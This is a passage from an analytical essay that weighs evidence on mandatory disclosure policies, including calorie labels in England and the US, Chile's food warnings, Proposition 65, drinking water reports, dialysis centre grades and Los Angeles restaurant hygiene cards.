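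Sixteen of the 25 studies in the review took place in real restaurants, cafeterias or supermarkets, which makes its main result more convincing than one from laboratories alone. But 18 of the 25 were of well-off or well-educated groups. Researchers also make sure that the labels are there, which a law cannot guarantee. And like the trial of payday loan envelopes, these trials test only how disclosure affects the people who read it, so the 1.8% leaves out the effect of any changes restaurants make to their dishes.

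### Surveys outside English restaurants

For *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy consumed* (2024), Polden, Jones and colleagues surveyed 6,578 customers at 330 outlets of large businesses in four areas of England. They did half the interviews between August and December 2021, and half in the same months of 2022, after calorie labelling had become mandatory. Interviewers told customers that the study was about dining habits. They asked them to guess the calories in their order, and then asked whether they had noticed and used any calorie labels. The researchers compared the guesses with the businesses' published figures.

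| Measure | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who noticed labels | 16.5% | 31.8% |
| Customers who used labels, as a share of everyone surveyed | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| Average underestimate of the calories in the order | 247 | 217 |
| Average calories bought | 1,007 | 1,081 |
| Average calories eaten | 909 | 983 |

Almost a third of customers noticed the labels, compared with the one or two shoppers in 1,000 who opened a software licence. Customers' guesses of the calories in their orders also improved by 61 calories, after adjustment for differences between the two groups, but were still far too low.

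About 6% of the 3,270 customers surveyed that year used the labels. These 209 people were 22% of the 959 who noticed a label. Reports of the survey often exaggerate how many people used the labels. For example, a University of Exeter press release, *Study evaluates impact of mandatory calorie labelling in bars, cafes and restaurants*, gives the figure as 22% of customers.

Calories bought rose by 11 per person after adjustment for factors such as customers' education, the type of outlet and the time of day. The 95% interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of 27 to a rise of 50. Polden and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a fall of 47 calories, the older Cochrane estimate. The interval excludes a fall that large, but not the newer estimate of 1.8%, which is only 18 calories on a 1,007-calorie order.

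The low rate of use is another reason to expect a small effect. The share of customers who used labels rose by four percentage points. If those additional users accounted for the whole effect, each would have to cut about 450 calories, nearly half an average order, to lower the overall average by 1.8%. Some may have done so by choosing a salad over a burger, and labels may influence people who don't report using them. But an effect much larger than 1.8% would be hard to reconcile with so few users.

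Customers without education beyond school were less likely to notice or use the labels, which fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that disclosure helps educated people most. However, Polden and colleagues found no sign that calories bought changed differently for these customers than for more educated ones.

The survey had no comparison group, and its first round took place soon after England lifted its pandemic restrictions. Essman, Burgoine and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy*, partly addressed these problems by comparing England with places without such a law, including Mexico and most of Canada. They used yearly online surveys of people who had recently visited a restaurant. Between 2021 and 2022, the share in England who noticed nutrition information on their last visit rose from 19.7% to 25.8%, an increase 4.8 points larger than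 elsewhere. The share who said they had ordered something different in the past six months because of such information rose from 15.2% to 17.7%, 2.8 points more than elsewhere.

These answers suggest that the law changed some orders, but people may not accurately remember why they chose a dish months ago. In 2022, 13.5% said that nutrition information had influenced their last order, twice the rate Polden and colleagues found when they asked people outside the restaurant. The share did not rise significantly more than in the comparison group after the law took effect.

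### Purchase records in Britain

Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing*, tried to measure the law's effect on the whole population. They used 13 weeks of records from before the law and 34 weeks from after it, taken from a market research panel of about 7,500 people in Great Britain who log the food and drink they buy outside the home.

Kalbus and colleagues compared purchases after the law with a projection of what people would have bought without it. They used purchases in Scotland and Wales, where the law did not apply, as a control series. A projection based on England alone would have been unreliable because in 2022 prices were rising quickly and people were returning to restaurants after the pandemic.

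Many chains, however, put calorie labels on their menus throughout Britain. Four large ones confirmed this to the researchers, and those four alone made up a fifth of the panel's purchases in Scotland and Wales. Their customers in the control series would also have seen labels, so Kalbus and colleagues removed all the large chains they could identify from that series. As a result, the study compared chains and independents in England with independents alone in Scotland and Wales. If inflation affected chains and independents differently, the method could attribute some of that difference to the law.

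When the law took effect, people in England bought an estimated 95.6 fewer calories a week than projected, with a 95% interval from 471.2 fewer to 280.0 more. The earlier average was 2,349 calories a week. The estimates also show weekly purchases rising by 5.1 calories each week, which would cancel the initial fall after about 19 weeks. Both the fall and the rise could easily be due to chance.

This null result cannot exclude the 1.8% reduction that the trials in the Cochrane review suggest. People in the UK get roughly 300 calories a day, or 2,100 a week, from food prepared outside the home. A 1.8% cut would be about 38 calories a week, but the study's interval extends about 376 calories on either side of its estimate, roughly ten times as far.

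Even 38 calories is too much to expect, because the law covers only large businesses. Before the law, people on the panel bought 922 calories a week from large chains, and 1.8% of that is about 17.

Kalbus and colleagues conclude that calorie labelling alone is unlikely to change food purchases significantly across the population. They may well be right, but the conclusion depends mostly on other studies. Their own interval includes a 20% fall, so it is weak evidence against even a large effect.

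The records also cannot show whether restaurants changed their recipes, only whether customers switched dishes. The panel's data supplier collected calorie figures only once, mostly in the summer of 2022, and the researchers had to estimate figures for 69% of products from similar ones. If a chain had cut the calories in its lasagne in April, the records would have listed the same calorie figure before and after.

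*The impact of the English calorie labelling policy on the energy content of food* (Luick, Bandy and colleagues, 2024) used sales records to track both purchases and menus in 142 workplace cafeterias. According to Kalbus and colleagues, the study found no change in the calories people bought, but the average calories on offer fell slightly each time the menu changed.

### Sales records from American chains

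American researchers have had far more sales data, because some states and cities required labels years before the national rule of 2018. Rummo, Mijanovich and colleagues (2023), in *Menu Labeling and Calories Purchased in Restaurants in a US National Fast Food Chain*, studied Taco Bell, which sells the same menu everywhere. They compared each of 474 restaurants covered by an early labelling law with a weighted average of similar restaurants elsewhere.

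Over the two years after labelling, customers bought about 25 fewer calories per transaction than expected from the comparison, with a narrow interval of 23.6 to 25.7 fewer. This was a 2.4% reduction from the starting average of 1,035 calories, close to the Cochrane figure, and it did not fade in the second year.

The finding is less certain than the interval suggests. Purchases hardly changed at the restaurants with labels but rose by 24 calories at the comparison restaurants. The result depends on the assumption that customers at the labelled restaurants would also have bought more if there had been no labels. About 94% of the labelled restaurants were in California, where some other local change could have held purchases down. In the two dozen outside California, the estimated effect was 1.8 calories and could easily have been zero.

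Other American studies have found both larger effects and none. *Changes in the calorie and nutrient content of purchased fast food meals* analysed sales at 104 restaurants in three southern states. Polden and colleagues report that it found a fall of 54 calories per transaction, but it had no comparison group. *Evaluation of the impact of calorie labeling on McDonald's restaurant menus* compared McDonald's, which added labels voluntarily in 2012, with five chains that did not. Adults bought 19 fewer calories at McDonald's relative to the other chains, with an interval from 112 fewer to 75 more. As in England, a study of a few thousand customers was too small to detect an effect of the size the trials suggest.

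### Changes to menus

If restaurants sell lighter food, customers can eat fewer calories without reading the labels. Kalbus and Rinaldi (2025), in *Calorie labelling regulations in England*, argue that this makes menu change a more promising way for the law to work, and perhaps a fairer one, because it requires little knowledge or effort from customers.

Essman, Burgoine and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets*, compared about 31,000 entries from the online menus of 78 English chains in September 2021 and September 2022. The average calorie content per item fell by 9 calories (confidence interval 1 to 16), or 2%, from 445 to 436.

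| Type of item | Average calories |
|---|---|
| On the menu only in 2021 | 458 |
| On the menu only in 2022 | 434 |
| On the menu in both years, 2021 figure | 437 |
| On the menu in both years, 2022 figure | 439 |

The fall in calories came from chains dropping items with somewhat more calories than average and adding items with fewer. Dishes that stayed on the menu had about the same number of calories as before, so there was little sign of reformulation, which would have helped customers who always order the same thing. Replacing a dish helps only customers who would have ordered it and now choose something with fewer calories.

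The average also combines increases and decreases. Average calories per item fell by 52 in pubs and 23 in restaurants but rose by 42 at fast food chains. They fell by 103 for burgers and rose by 88 for sandwiches. The share of items above 600 calories, the most that official guidance recommends for a meal, stayed at about 22%.

The 9-calorie figure is adjusted for changes in the mix of food types. Without that adjustment, the fall was 21 calories, partly because menus listed more drinks and side dishes and fewer main courses. The larger figure describes the menu as a customer sees it, but a longer drinks list doesn't reduce the calories in a main course.

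Essman and colleagues had no sales figures, so a rarely ordered soup counts as much as a best-selling burger. They also had no comparison group, although earlier research had found that British menus were stable between 2018 and 2020. The study could have missed some of the law's effect, because the government announced its plans in 2020 and chains may have changed dishes before September 2021. It also covers only the chains that already published calorie figures online before the law took effect, about 30% of those to which the law applies. If being forced to measure calories changes a company's behaviour, the effect should be greatest among chains that had never counted them, which the study excludes.

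The American pattern is similar. Grummon, Petimar and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants*, followed 59 chains from 2012 to 2019. The calorie content of dishes that stayed on the menu did not change after labelling. Dishes introduced after labelling averaged 113 fewer calories than those introduced before it, but they made up too little of the menu to lower the overall average measurably. When the researchers left out items that lasted less than a year, the difference shrank to 62 calories and could have been due to chance.

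Interviews help explain why chains made these changes. For *Implementation and enforcement of mandatory calorie labelling regulations for the out-of-home sector* (2025), Essman, Bishop and colleagues interviewed 11 people from food businesses and trade organisations and nine local officials. A manager at a pub chain said that where there was "potential embarrassment we took those dishes off the menu". Some companies worried about press coverage of extremely high figures. Others preferred to reduce calories gradually so that customers wouldn't notice, or saw no reason to change a dish that customers liked. Several thought people eat out as a treat and pay little attention to calories.

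These accounts resemble the telltale heart effect, in which companies respond to an audience that mostly isn't paying attention. The fear of embarrassment had some basis, because one journalist can publicise a 2,000-calorie dish even if few diners read the menu closely. That fear also gives companies a reason to remove only their highest-calorie dishes, which is consistent with a small fall in the average calorie count. The evidence that the law caused the fall is limited, because a handful of interviews cannot show how common this motive was.

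### Inaccurate and missing labels

Nearly all these studies rely on the calorie figures that businesses publish. Finlay, Jones and colleagues (2025) checked such figures in *Accuracy of menu calorie labelling in the England out-of-home food sector*. In April and May 2024 they bought food from 60 outlets in Liverpool and Milton Keynes and measured the calories in 295 items by bomb calorimetry, which involves burning a sample and recording the heat it gives off.

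English rules allow a calorie label to be wrong by up to 20%, but 35% of the 236 items in the main sample were outside that margin. The label was too high for 23% of items and too low for 11%. Pubs had the highest share outside the margin, at 46%, perhaps because their cooks have more freedom over portions and ingredients. Labels differed from the laboratory results by an average of 99 calories in either direction.

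Even with errors of this size, a customer can learn from labels that a pie has far more calories than a soup, but small differences between dishes are unreliable. The errors also weaken the menu evidence, because a 2% fall in published calories could come partly from a new method of calculation rather than a change in the food.

Inspectors would struggle to find the errors. Finlay and colleagues also picked one item with a doubtful-looking label from each menu, and these labels were about as accurate as the rest. Only a laboratory test can show whether a label is accurate, and local authorities rarely pay for one. Officials told Essman and colleagues that calorie labels ranked near the bottom of their priorities, well below allergens, which can kill someone the same day. The government gave them no extra money for the work. One official spoke of "presumed compliance", and others took the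 lack of complaints as a sign that businesses were obeying the law.

That presumption was wrong. According to *Point-of-choice kilocalorie labelling practices in large, out-of-home food businesses*, 20% of the outlets that researchers visited after the law took effect had no labels, and 85% did not fully follow the guidance. Compliance was still incomplete in April 2025, when Huse and Kalbus (2026) checked the websites of 77 large businesses for *Compliance With England's Calorie Labeling Regulations 3 Years After Policy Implementation*. All of them published calories somewhere, but only 52% did so on the first menu a visitor would see. Others made people click on each dish or download a separate document. Only 20% met all the criteria. In the United States, by comparison, 94% of the highest-earning chains had labels by the end of 2018.

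Defenders of the law can attribute only part of the disappointing English results to weak enforcement. Customers cannot respond to missing labels, so better enforcement could help, but the trials suggest that customers would choose only about 2% fewer calories even if every outlet displayed its labels.

### Whether a small effect counts as failure

The English law aims to help customers make informed choices and to encourage companies to offer lower-calorie food. It has had some success with the first aim, because more people notice calories and their guesses are less wrong. Its success with the second is small and uncertain.

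A generous estimate of the labels' effect would combine the responses of customers and companies. If people choose 1.8% fewer calories from any given menu, and companies also cut the calories on their menus by 2%, the 922 calories a week that people buy from large chains would fall by about 35, or five a day. That is a quarter of 1% of the 2,000 calories an adult needs each day. Kalbus and colleagues cite a model that predicted a 0.31% reduction in obesity over 20 years, but that prediction was based on labels cutting 47 calories from each meal. If the cut were 11 calories, the predicted reduction would presumably be about a quarter as large.

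Such a small benefit could still justify the law if the cost were low, but the businesses Essman and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether it was. A manager at one café chain called it "a huge cost", mainly because of the technology, while a manager at another said it cost nothing extra to add figures to menu boards the chain was going to print anyway. The law costs the government little, partly because officials check so little.

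Labels may also harm people with eating disorders. Kalbus and colleagues cite interviews in which some described damage to their recovery. Interviews cannot show how common this harm is, so it is difficult to weigh against a reduction of five calories a day for everyone else, but the small group at risk may be badly affected. The government recommended a cheap remedy, which was for restaurants to keep menus without calories for customers who ask, but only 12% of the labelled outlets that researchers visited could provide one.

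On this evidence, calorie labelling is a weak policy but not a failed one. It would be a poor substitute for stronger measures, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that disclosure lets legislators treat a problem as solved. That doesn't seem to have happened in England, which has also taxed sugary drinks and restricted advertising for unhealthy food. The drinks tax led to much more reformulation than calorie labels have, probably because it gave manufacturers a clear target. Taking 50 calories out of a restaurant dish only slightly lowers the number on the menu, whereas taking enough sugar out of a drink can exempt it from the tax, just as reformulating a packaged food in Chile can exempt it from a warning label.

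## Evidence that companies change their products and practices

If a food company changes a recipe to avoid a warning label, even shoppers who never look at labels get a healthier product. Ginger Jin relies on effects like this in a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review. Jin argued that their case assumes, without saying so, that disclosure works only if consumers use the information well.

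Jin gave two reasons why companies might improve even if consumers ignore the information. First, a company that must publish a figure can no longer claim that it doesn't know about the problem. When American carmakers had to disclose how likely their sport utility vehicles were to roll over, they measured the risk, improved the measurement over time and adopted industry standards to reduce it. Second, managers may fear looking bad. After Congress required factories in 1986 to report their toxic pollution, some large companies promised cuts of up to 90% before the first reports came out. Jin also counted companies' manipulation of their figures as evidence for this view, because they would not bother if the figures had no effect on their business.

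A promise to cut pollution doesn't show that pollution fell, and a short essay may include only successful examples. There is better evidence for Jin's examples of water suppliers and dialysis centres, and for two laws that the essay doesn't mention, one in Chile and one in California.

### Warning labels on Chilean food

Chile's Food Act took effect in June 2016. Packaged food must carry a warning such as "High in sugar" on the front if it exceeds a set concentration of sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat, and one product can carry up to four. The limits apply only to foods with added sugar, salt, fat, honey or syrup, so plain oats need no label despite their calories. Chile announced from the start that the limits would tighten in three stages.

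| Limit per 100 g or 100 ml | June 2016 | June 2018 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar in solid food | 22.5 g | 15 g | 10 g |
| Sugar in liquids | 6 g | 5 g | 5 g |
| Calories in solid food | 350 | 300 | 275 |
| Calories in liquids | 100 | 80 | 70 |

Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, studied the law's effect on all kinds of food, using sales records from Walmart, which makes over 40% of Chile's supermarket sales. They followed about 524,000 regular customers from May 2015 to March 2018. After the law, for each dollar spent, these customers bought 9% less sugar (down from 27.3 to 24.9 grams) and 6% fewer calories (down from 488 to 457). The declines were similar when measured by the amount of food bought, so higher prices do not explain them.

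Barahona and colleagues separated the effect of shoppers' choices from that of companies' recipe changes by calculating the totals twice, once with each product's actual content and once with its 2016 content. Suppose a shopper used to buy two yogurts with 12 grams of sugar each. The shopper now buys one of those and one with 6 grams, and the maker has cut the sweeter recipe to 9 grams. At 2016 values, the shopper's sugar falls from 24 to 18 grams because of the change in choice. The actual total is 15 grams, so reformulation accounts for the further 3-gram drop.

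Both shoppers and companies contributed to the fall in Chile, but Barahona and colleagues plot the split on a chart without giving figures. The split is also approximate. If a shopper switches to a soft drink because its maker has cut the sugar and lost the label, the calculation at 2016 values still counts the drink as sugary. Those values date from January 2016, seven months after Chile announced the final rules, so they miss any recipe changes companies made before then.

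The law applied to the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group for the overall totals. A general move towards healthier food could account for part of the 9%. The Food Act also banned selling labelled products in schools and advertising them to children under 14. A company that avoided the label also avoided those bans, so some of the reformulation may be a response to the bans rather than the disclosure.

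### Yogurt and cookies

Companies changed recipes mainly where it was cheap to do so. By 2018 they had reformulated nearly all the yogurts that were above the sugar limit in 2016, but only 5% of the cookies that would have needed a label. A yogurt maker can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener that tastes much the same. Sugar also gives a cookie bulk, so a cookie made with sweetener may crumble. Companies were more likely to change a product if it was only slightly over the limit.

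Many of the new recipes ended up just below the limit. This is the best evidence that the law caused the changes, because a general trend towards less sugar would not explain why they stopped at 6 grams per 100 millilitres. By 2021, after the limit for liquids had dropped to 5 grams, most liquid products had changed again and were just below the new limit. Solid foods changed much less, apart from yogurts sold by weight. Some sugary soft drinks never changed, probably because their makers already sold sugar-free versions.

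A limit gives companies no reason to improve a product that will stay above it. A cookie maker that cut the sugar in its recipe from 40% to 30% would still have to print the warning. Companies might also have improved one nutrient at the expense of another. Barahona and colleagues report little sign of this, but their table shows that sodium rose by an average of 206 milligrams per 100 grams in solid foods that got below the sugar limit, an increase they do not discuss.

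### Shoppers who read the labels

Chilean shoppers noticed the warnings and acted on them. Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled cereals, and sales of labelled soft drinks fell by about 10% relative to unlabelled ones. Candy and burger patties showed no clear change. Shoppers switched to other products of the same kind rather than to different kinds of food. Cereal, for example, made up 9.9% of spending on breakfast foods both before and after the law.

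Labels seem to have changed purchases most where they corrected a mistaken belief. In a survey of 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, people's estimates of the sugar in soft drinks closely matched the true figures, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was only 0.23 for calories in cereals. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) compared individual cereals and found that demand for labelled cereals that people had wrongly thought healthy fell by 40% relative to unlabelled ones. Demand for cereals that people already knew to be high in sugar or calories fell only slightly and temporarily.

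Cereal makers in Chile had good reason to expect that a label would reduce their sales, and they acted on that expectation, much as Fung and colleagues' action cycle predicts. Chile is therefore not an example of a law that works even though nobody reads the labels.

The cereal study also indicates how much of the labels' benefit a researcher would miss by studying only readers. Barahona and colleagues used their records to model the cereal market with and without company responses. With prices and recipes fixed, the labels gave consumers a benefit equal to 1.1% of cereal spending, mostly through better diets and lower spending. When companies could change both prices and recipes, the benefit was about 70% larger. Roughly two-fifths of the total therefore came from companies' responses, even though unlabelled cereals became 5.5% more expensive relative to labelled ones. The share depends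 on the model's assumptions, but trials like those of calorie labels and payday loan envelopes don't measure any of it.

### Cancer warnings in California

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. The state keeps a list of about 900 chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm, and a business must warn people if its products or premises could expose them to harmful amounts of one. Companies can avoid the warning by reducing the chemical to below a "safe harbor" level.

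Jennifer Ohayon, a researcher at the nonprofit Silent Spring Institute, interviewed 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers about how the law affects their decisions. According to the institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025), 78% said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among the manufacturers, 81% used the list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63% said the law also led them to reformulate products sold outside California. Ohayon found that the strongest motive was reluctance to put the word "cancer" on a product.

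The interviews also support the idea that disclosure forces companies to measure. To know whether a product needs a warning, a company has to find out what its suppliers put in their materials. Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision making, research shows* reports that 69% of interviewees used the law to request this information, and that several had dropped suppliers that would not change their formulas.

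The sample is small (78% is 25 people) and doesn't represent every company that sells in California. It included leading "green" cleaning brands, which probably care more than most companies about the list. Interviewees described their own companies' conduct, and because the companies are anonymous, outsiders cannot check those accounts against the products. The interviews are good evidence of how the law can influence a company, but not of how often it does or how much exposure it prevents.

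### Chemicals in people's bodies

If companies removed listed chemicals on a large scale, people should have less of them in their blood and urine. In *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024) checked this for 37 chemicals, using samples that a national health survey collected between 1999 and 2016. Only 11 of the 37 could be compared before and after listing, because California added the others to its list outside those years or not at all.

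Levels of most of the 11 chemicals fell after listing, both in California and elsewhere. But levels of the monitored chemicals generally fell nationwide, whether or not California had listed them. Comparing California with other states could miss the law's effect, because if companies changed their products nationally, as many interviewees said, people in every state would benefit. Knox and colleagues attribute the falls to growing scientific, regulatory and public attention to these chemicals, of which Proposition 65 is only a part.

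The clearest pattern is a shift from listed chemicals to unlisted substitutes. After California listed bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics and receipt paper, the typical level in people's bodies fell by 15%, while the level of bisphenol S, an unlisted close relative, rose by 20%. Environmental Health News' *Stricter toxic chemical rules reduce Californians' exposures* describes a similar sequence for two chemicals used in plastics. DEHP levels fell among Californians after the state listed it in 2003, while levels of its unlisted relative DiNP rose. DiNP levels then fell after the state listed it in 2013.

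This timing suggests that listing influences what manufacturers use, since a general decline in toxic chemicals would not explain the rise in substitutes. It also suggests that the benefit is smaller than the fall in listed chemicals implies, because a substitute may be just as harmful. The evidence is still thin. The survey visits only 15 locations a year nationwide, and Megan Schwarzman, who worked on both studies, said its design is not suited to detecting the effects of state policy.

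Silent Spring Institute also has a financial connection to the law. According to its *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.*, the study of body levels was partly funded by payments that private litigants in Proposition 65 cases directed to the institute in place of civil penalties.

### Lawsuits and over-warning

Private citizens can sue businesses that fail to give a required warning, and these lawsuits may have caused some of the changes that interviewees attributed to the warning itself. Interviewees said that removing a chemical also removed the threat of litigation. OEHHA, the state agency that runs the list, says that some businesses reformulate voluntarily and others after an enforcement action.

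Lawsuits explain only part of why companies change their products, because a company can protect itself from them just by printing the warning. If it pays to change its product instead, it must expect the warning to hurt it with customers, retailers or the press. That stigma helps explain why some companies remove the chemical, but the threat of a lawsuit is why they take the law seriously. Without it, many might ignore the law and leave the chemical in.

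Other companies respond by warning too much. The law firm Steptoe, which argues for industry, says that many businesses print warnings purely as a precaution against litigation, and that Californians now see so many that the warnings have lost their effect. A missing warning can lead to an expensive lawsuit, while an unnecessary one carries little legal risk, so a cautious company will warn even when the danger is negligible. Enforcement of the law therefore helps to create disclosure fatigue, because shoppers who can't tell a serious warning from a precautionary one can reasonably ignore them all.

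Steptoe also argues that lawsuits mainly benefit the people who bring them, that their costs raise prices, and that the state listed some chemicals based only on animal studies. Federal courts accepted part of this argument in 2025, when they ruled against requiring cancer warnings for acrylamide in food and titanium dioxide in cosmetics. Steptoe doubts that Proposition 65 adds much to other environmental laws. Michael Freund, a lawyer who spent decades representing groups opposed to toxic emissions, disagrees. He said in Scientific American's *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They're Quietly Dropping Them* that every company in those cases had permits for what it was doing. Both lawyers describe the law from the side they represented in court.

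Even if there are so many warnings that the public ignores them, a manufacturer may still reformulate a product because it fears having to print one. Loewenstein and colleagues expected this fear to lessen as sellers learned how few people read disclosures, yet Ohayon's interviewees still described it nearly 40 years after the law passed. The continuing threat of lawsuits is probably one reason.

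### Water suppliers whose customers cannot leave

American water suppliers are a better test of whether disclosure can work without customers switching, because nearly all are local monopolies. Households also drink so little of the water they use that a supplier would lose almost nothing if everyone drank bottled water.

Since 1999, water suppliers have had to report each year on contaminants and any breaches of drinking water standards. Those that serve at least 10,000 people must mail the report to customers. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) compared trends at larger and smaller suppliers, using records from 517 Massachusetts systems from 1990 to 2003. Before the rule, the large suppliers averaged about one violation every two years. Bennear and Olmstead estimated that mailing reports reduced these suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44%. *Information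 Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, their own summary of the research, puts the reduction in the more serious health violations at 40% to 57%. Jin's essay reports these figures correctly.

*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), a later national study, covered 46,900 water systems from 1990 to 2001. For their main comparison, Baker and colleagues matched each supplier that had to publish a report, for example in a local newspaper, with a similar one that only had to provide a report on request because it had 500 or fewer customers. They then compared how the suppliers' violations changed. Health violations fell by about a third, or roughly four a year for every 100 systems, from a base of 12. The effect held steady over the four years they could observe, so there was no sign that suppliers relaxed once they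 saw how customers reacted.

Baker and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the Massachusetts result, but the two studies tested different things. In Massachusetts, mailing the report appeared to cause the improvement. In the national study, requiring suppliers to mail the report had no clear effect beyond that of requiring them to publish it when Baker and colleagues compared the most closely matched suppliers, and only a small additional effect when they pooled all the groups. If pressure from readers had caused the improvement, mailed reports should have had more effect than newspaper notices, so the national study fits the company route better than the reader route.

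Researchers know less about why suppliers improved. Bennear and Olmstead at first suspected political pressure, and thought it unlikely that suppliers had learned anything, because suppliers already reported violations to the state. In later work with Baker, they found that the effect was no larger in richer, better educated or more Democratic counties, and they now think it more likely that suppliers paid closer attention and improved their procedures. This is an inference, because they had no data on procedures. Political pressure could still be the cause if people in rich and poor counties complain equally about bacteria in their water.

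The size of the effect is uncertain too. When Baker and colleagues left out the 4,147 suppliers that serve more than 10,000 people and allowed fully for differences in size, they no longer detected an effect, so a small number of large suppliers may account for much of it. Suppliers also do their own sampling, and earlier research in Massachusetts found that some sampled strategically to avoid recording a violation. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally. They did check whether suppliers had killed more bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which can create other harmful chemicals, and found no increase in violations involving those chemicals.

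The suppliers were also subject to legal limits on contaminants, so publishing a violation meant admitting that they had broken the law. The studies therefore don't show what publication would achieve without those limits.

### Grades for dialysis centres

People whose kidneys have failed typically need dialysis three times a week to stay alive. Medicare, the public insurance programme that pays for most dialysis in the United States, has published a grade for each dialysis centre since 2001. The grade shows whether patient survival over four years was better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, after allowing for patients' age and illnesses.

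Ramanarayanan and Snyder (2012), in *Information Disclosure and Firm Performance*, compared centres just on either side of the line between two grades, which had almost the same survival rates but received different grades. Simply following the worst centres would have exaggerated the effect of the grades, because a centre that has an unlucky year will usually do better the next year anyway. The comparison was possible because Medicare changed its method in 2008, which cut the share of centres with the middle grade from 96% to about 80% and left many more centres near a line.

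Centres that narrowly received the worst grade improved their national ranking on death rates that year by 11 to 19 percentile points more than centres that narrowly avoided it. Centres that narrowly earned the best grade did not improve. Medicare told centres their new grades in June 2008 but did not publish them until December, so the improvement began before patients could have reacted to them.

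A few deaths can move a centre a long way in the ranking. One centre with 14 deaths among 138 patients stood at the 24th percentile, and another with 15 deaths among 130 patients stood at the 45th. The improvement was also brief. By 2009, centres with the worst grade were on average no longer doing measurably better than those just across the cutoff. The improvement lasted only at centres whose best year was about to drop out of the four-year average, and losing that year would otherwise have pushed their next grade down.

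Some of the improvement may not have helped patients. Centres can raise their survival rates by turning away patients who are sicker than their records suggest, or by passing them on to another centre. Ramanarayanan and Snyder could not observe this directly, so they estimated how prone each centre was to doing it from the share of its patients' deaths that Medicare attributed to other centres. Centres with higher scores on this index improved more. They conclude that patient selection drove much of the gain, but a centre one standard deviation higher on the index improved by only about 3 percentile points more, on top of a base gain of about 19. Selection probably contributed, but their evidence does not show that it explains most of the improvement.

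Jin's summary that the ratings had no impact on patient numbers also omits a change in the mix of patients. The estimates for total numbers are too imprecise to show whether they rose or fell, but at centres with the worst grade, the share of patients who had not seen a kidney specialist before starting treatment rose by about 13 percentage points, and fewer experienced patients transferred in. Better-informed patients seem to have avoided these centres, leaving them with a larger share of less-informed patients.

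A later disclosure programme produced stronger results. *Quality Transparency and Healthcare Competition* found that after Medicare had to publish more quality data from 2012, referrals to low-quality centres fell, centres hired more skilled staff and fewer patients went to hospital. Competitors also became 27% more likely to open near low-quality centres. The paper found no sign that managers had manipulated their scores. But the programme also attached a financial penalty to low scores, as slides from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2022) explain, so publication may not account for all of these changes.

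### When companies respond

These cases share four features to varying degrees: a simple measure of the problem, a clear threshold between good and bad results, an affordable way for companies to improve, and some harm to companies that look bad. Researchers and defenders of disclosure tend to write about successes, so a list of features drawn from successes could be misleading. Differences within each case are more informative.

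The evidence is strongest that companies change when the fix is affordable. Chilean yogurt and cookie makers faced the same law, label and date but responded in opposite ways. There is also good evidence that thresholds matter. Chilean recipes clustered just below the limit, and dialysis centres with nearly identical records behaved differently once one of them had a bad grade. English restaurants, which must publish calories but have no such threshold, dropped some high-calorie dishes but hardly changed their recipes.

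A food company can look up the sugar in its product, but a business covered by Proposition 65 may find it hard to work out how much of a chemical each customer will absorb. Many print the warning as a precaution, which makes it harder to tell safe products from unsafe ones.

In all four cases, companies had reasons to change besides embarrassment. Chilean companies faced advertising bans, Californian ones faced lawsuits, water suppliers had broken legal standards, and dialysis centres depended on Medicare for most of their income. Jin is right that disclosure can change companies without first changing most readers' choices, and the national water study is the best support for that claim. But the evidence is mostly about disclosure combined with other pressure, so it gives little indication of what a company would do if it had only its reputation to lose.

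A simple measure with a clear threshold is also easy to improve without improving what it is meant to measure. A manufacturer can replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one that is just as toxic. A dialysis centre can earn a better grade by treating its patients well or by sending the sickest ones elsewhere, and a patient who sees only the grade cannot tell which it did.

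## Public grades and report cards: improvement or gaming

Restaurant hygiene grades became the standard example of disclosure that works largely because of one study of Los Angeles. It found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after they had to display their grades, and that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Fung and colleagues made the grades their model of a well-designed disclosure, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider cited them as a success. Later researchers disputed the hospital finding. Their criticism also makes the higher scores harder to interpret, because a score can rise when a kitchen gets cleaner or when an inspector gets more lenient.

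### Grade cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection grades in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to adopt the rule. Until a city adopted it, restaurants there received a grade card but did not have to display it.

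In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined inspection results with sales tax records and hospital admissions. The average score rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 by the end of 1998. About eight of those 15 points came from a change in the scoring rules six months before the cards were introduced. Jin and Leslie attributed gains of 4.4 points to compulsory cards and 3.3 points to voluntary ones.

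Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants.

An A therefore gave owners a financial reason to clean their kitchens, but also to pressure inspectors. Jin and Leslie checked for this problem using hospital admissions, since generous marking would not stop people from falling ill. They found that admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

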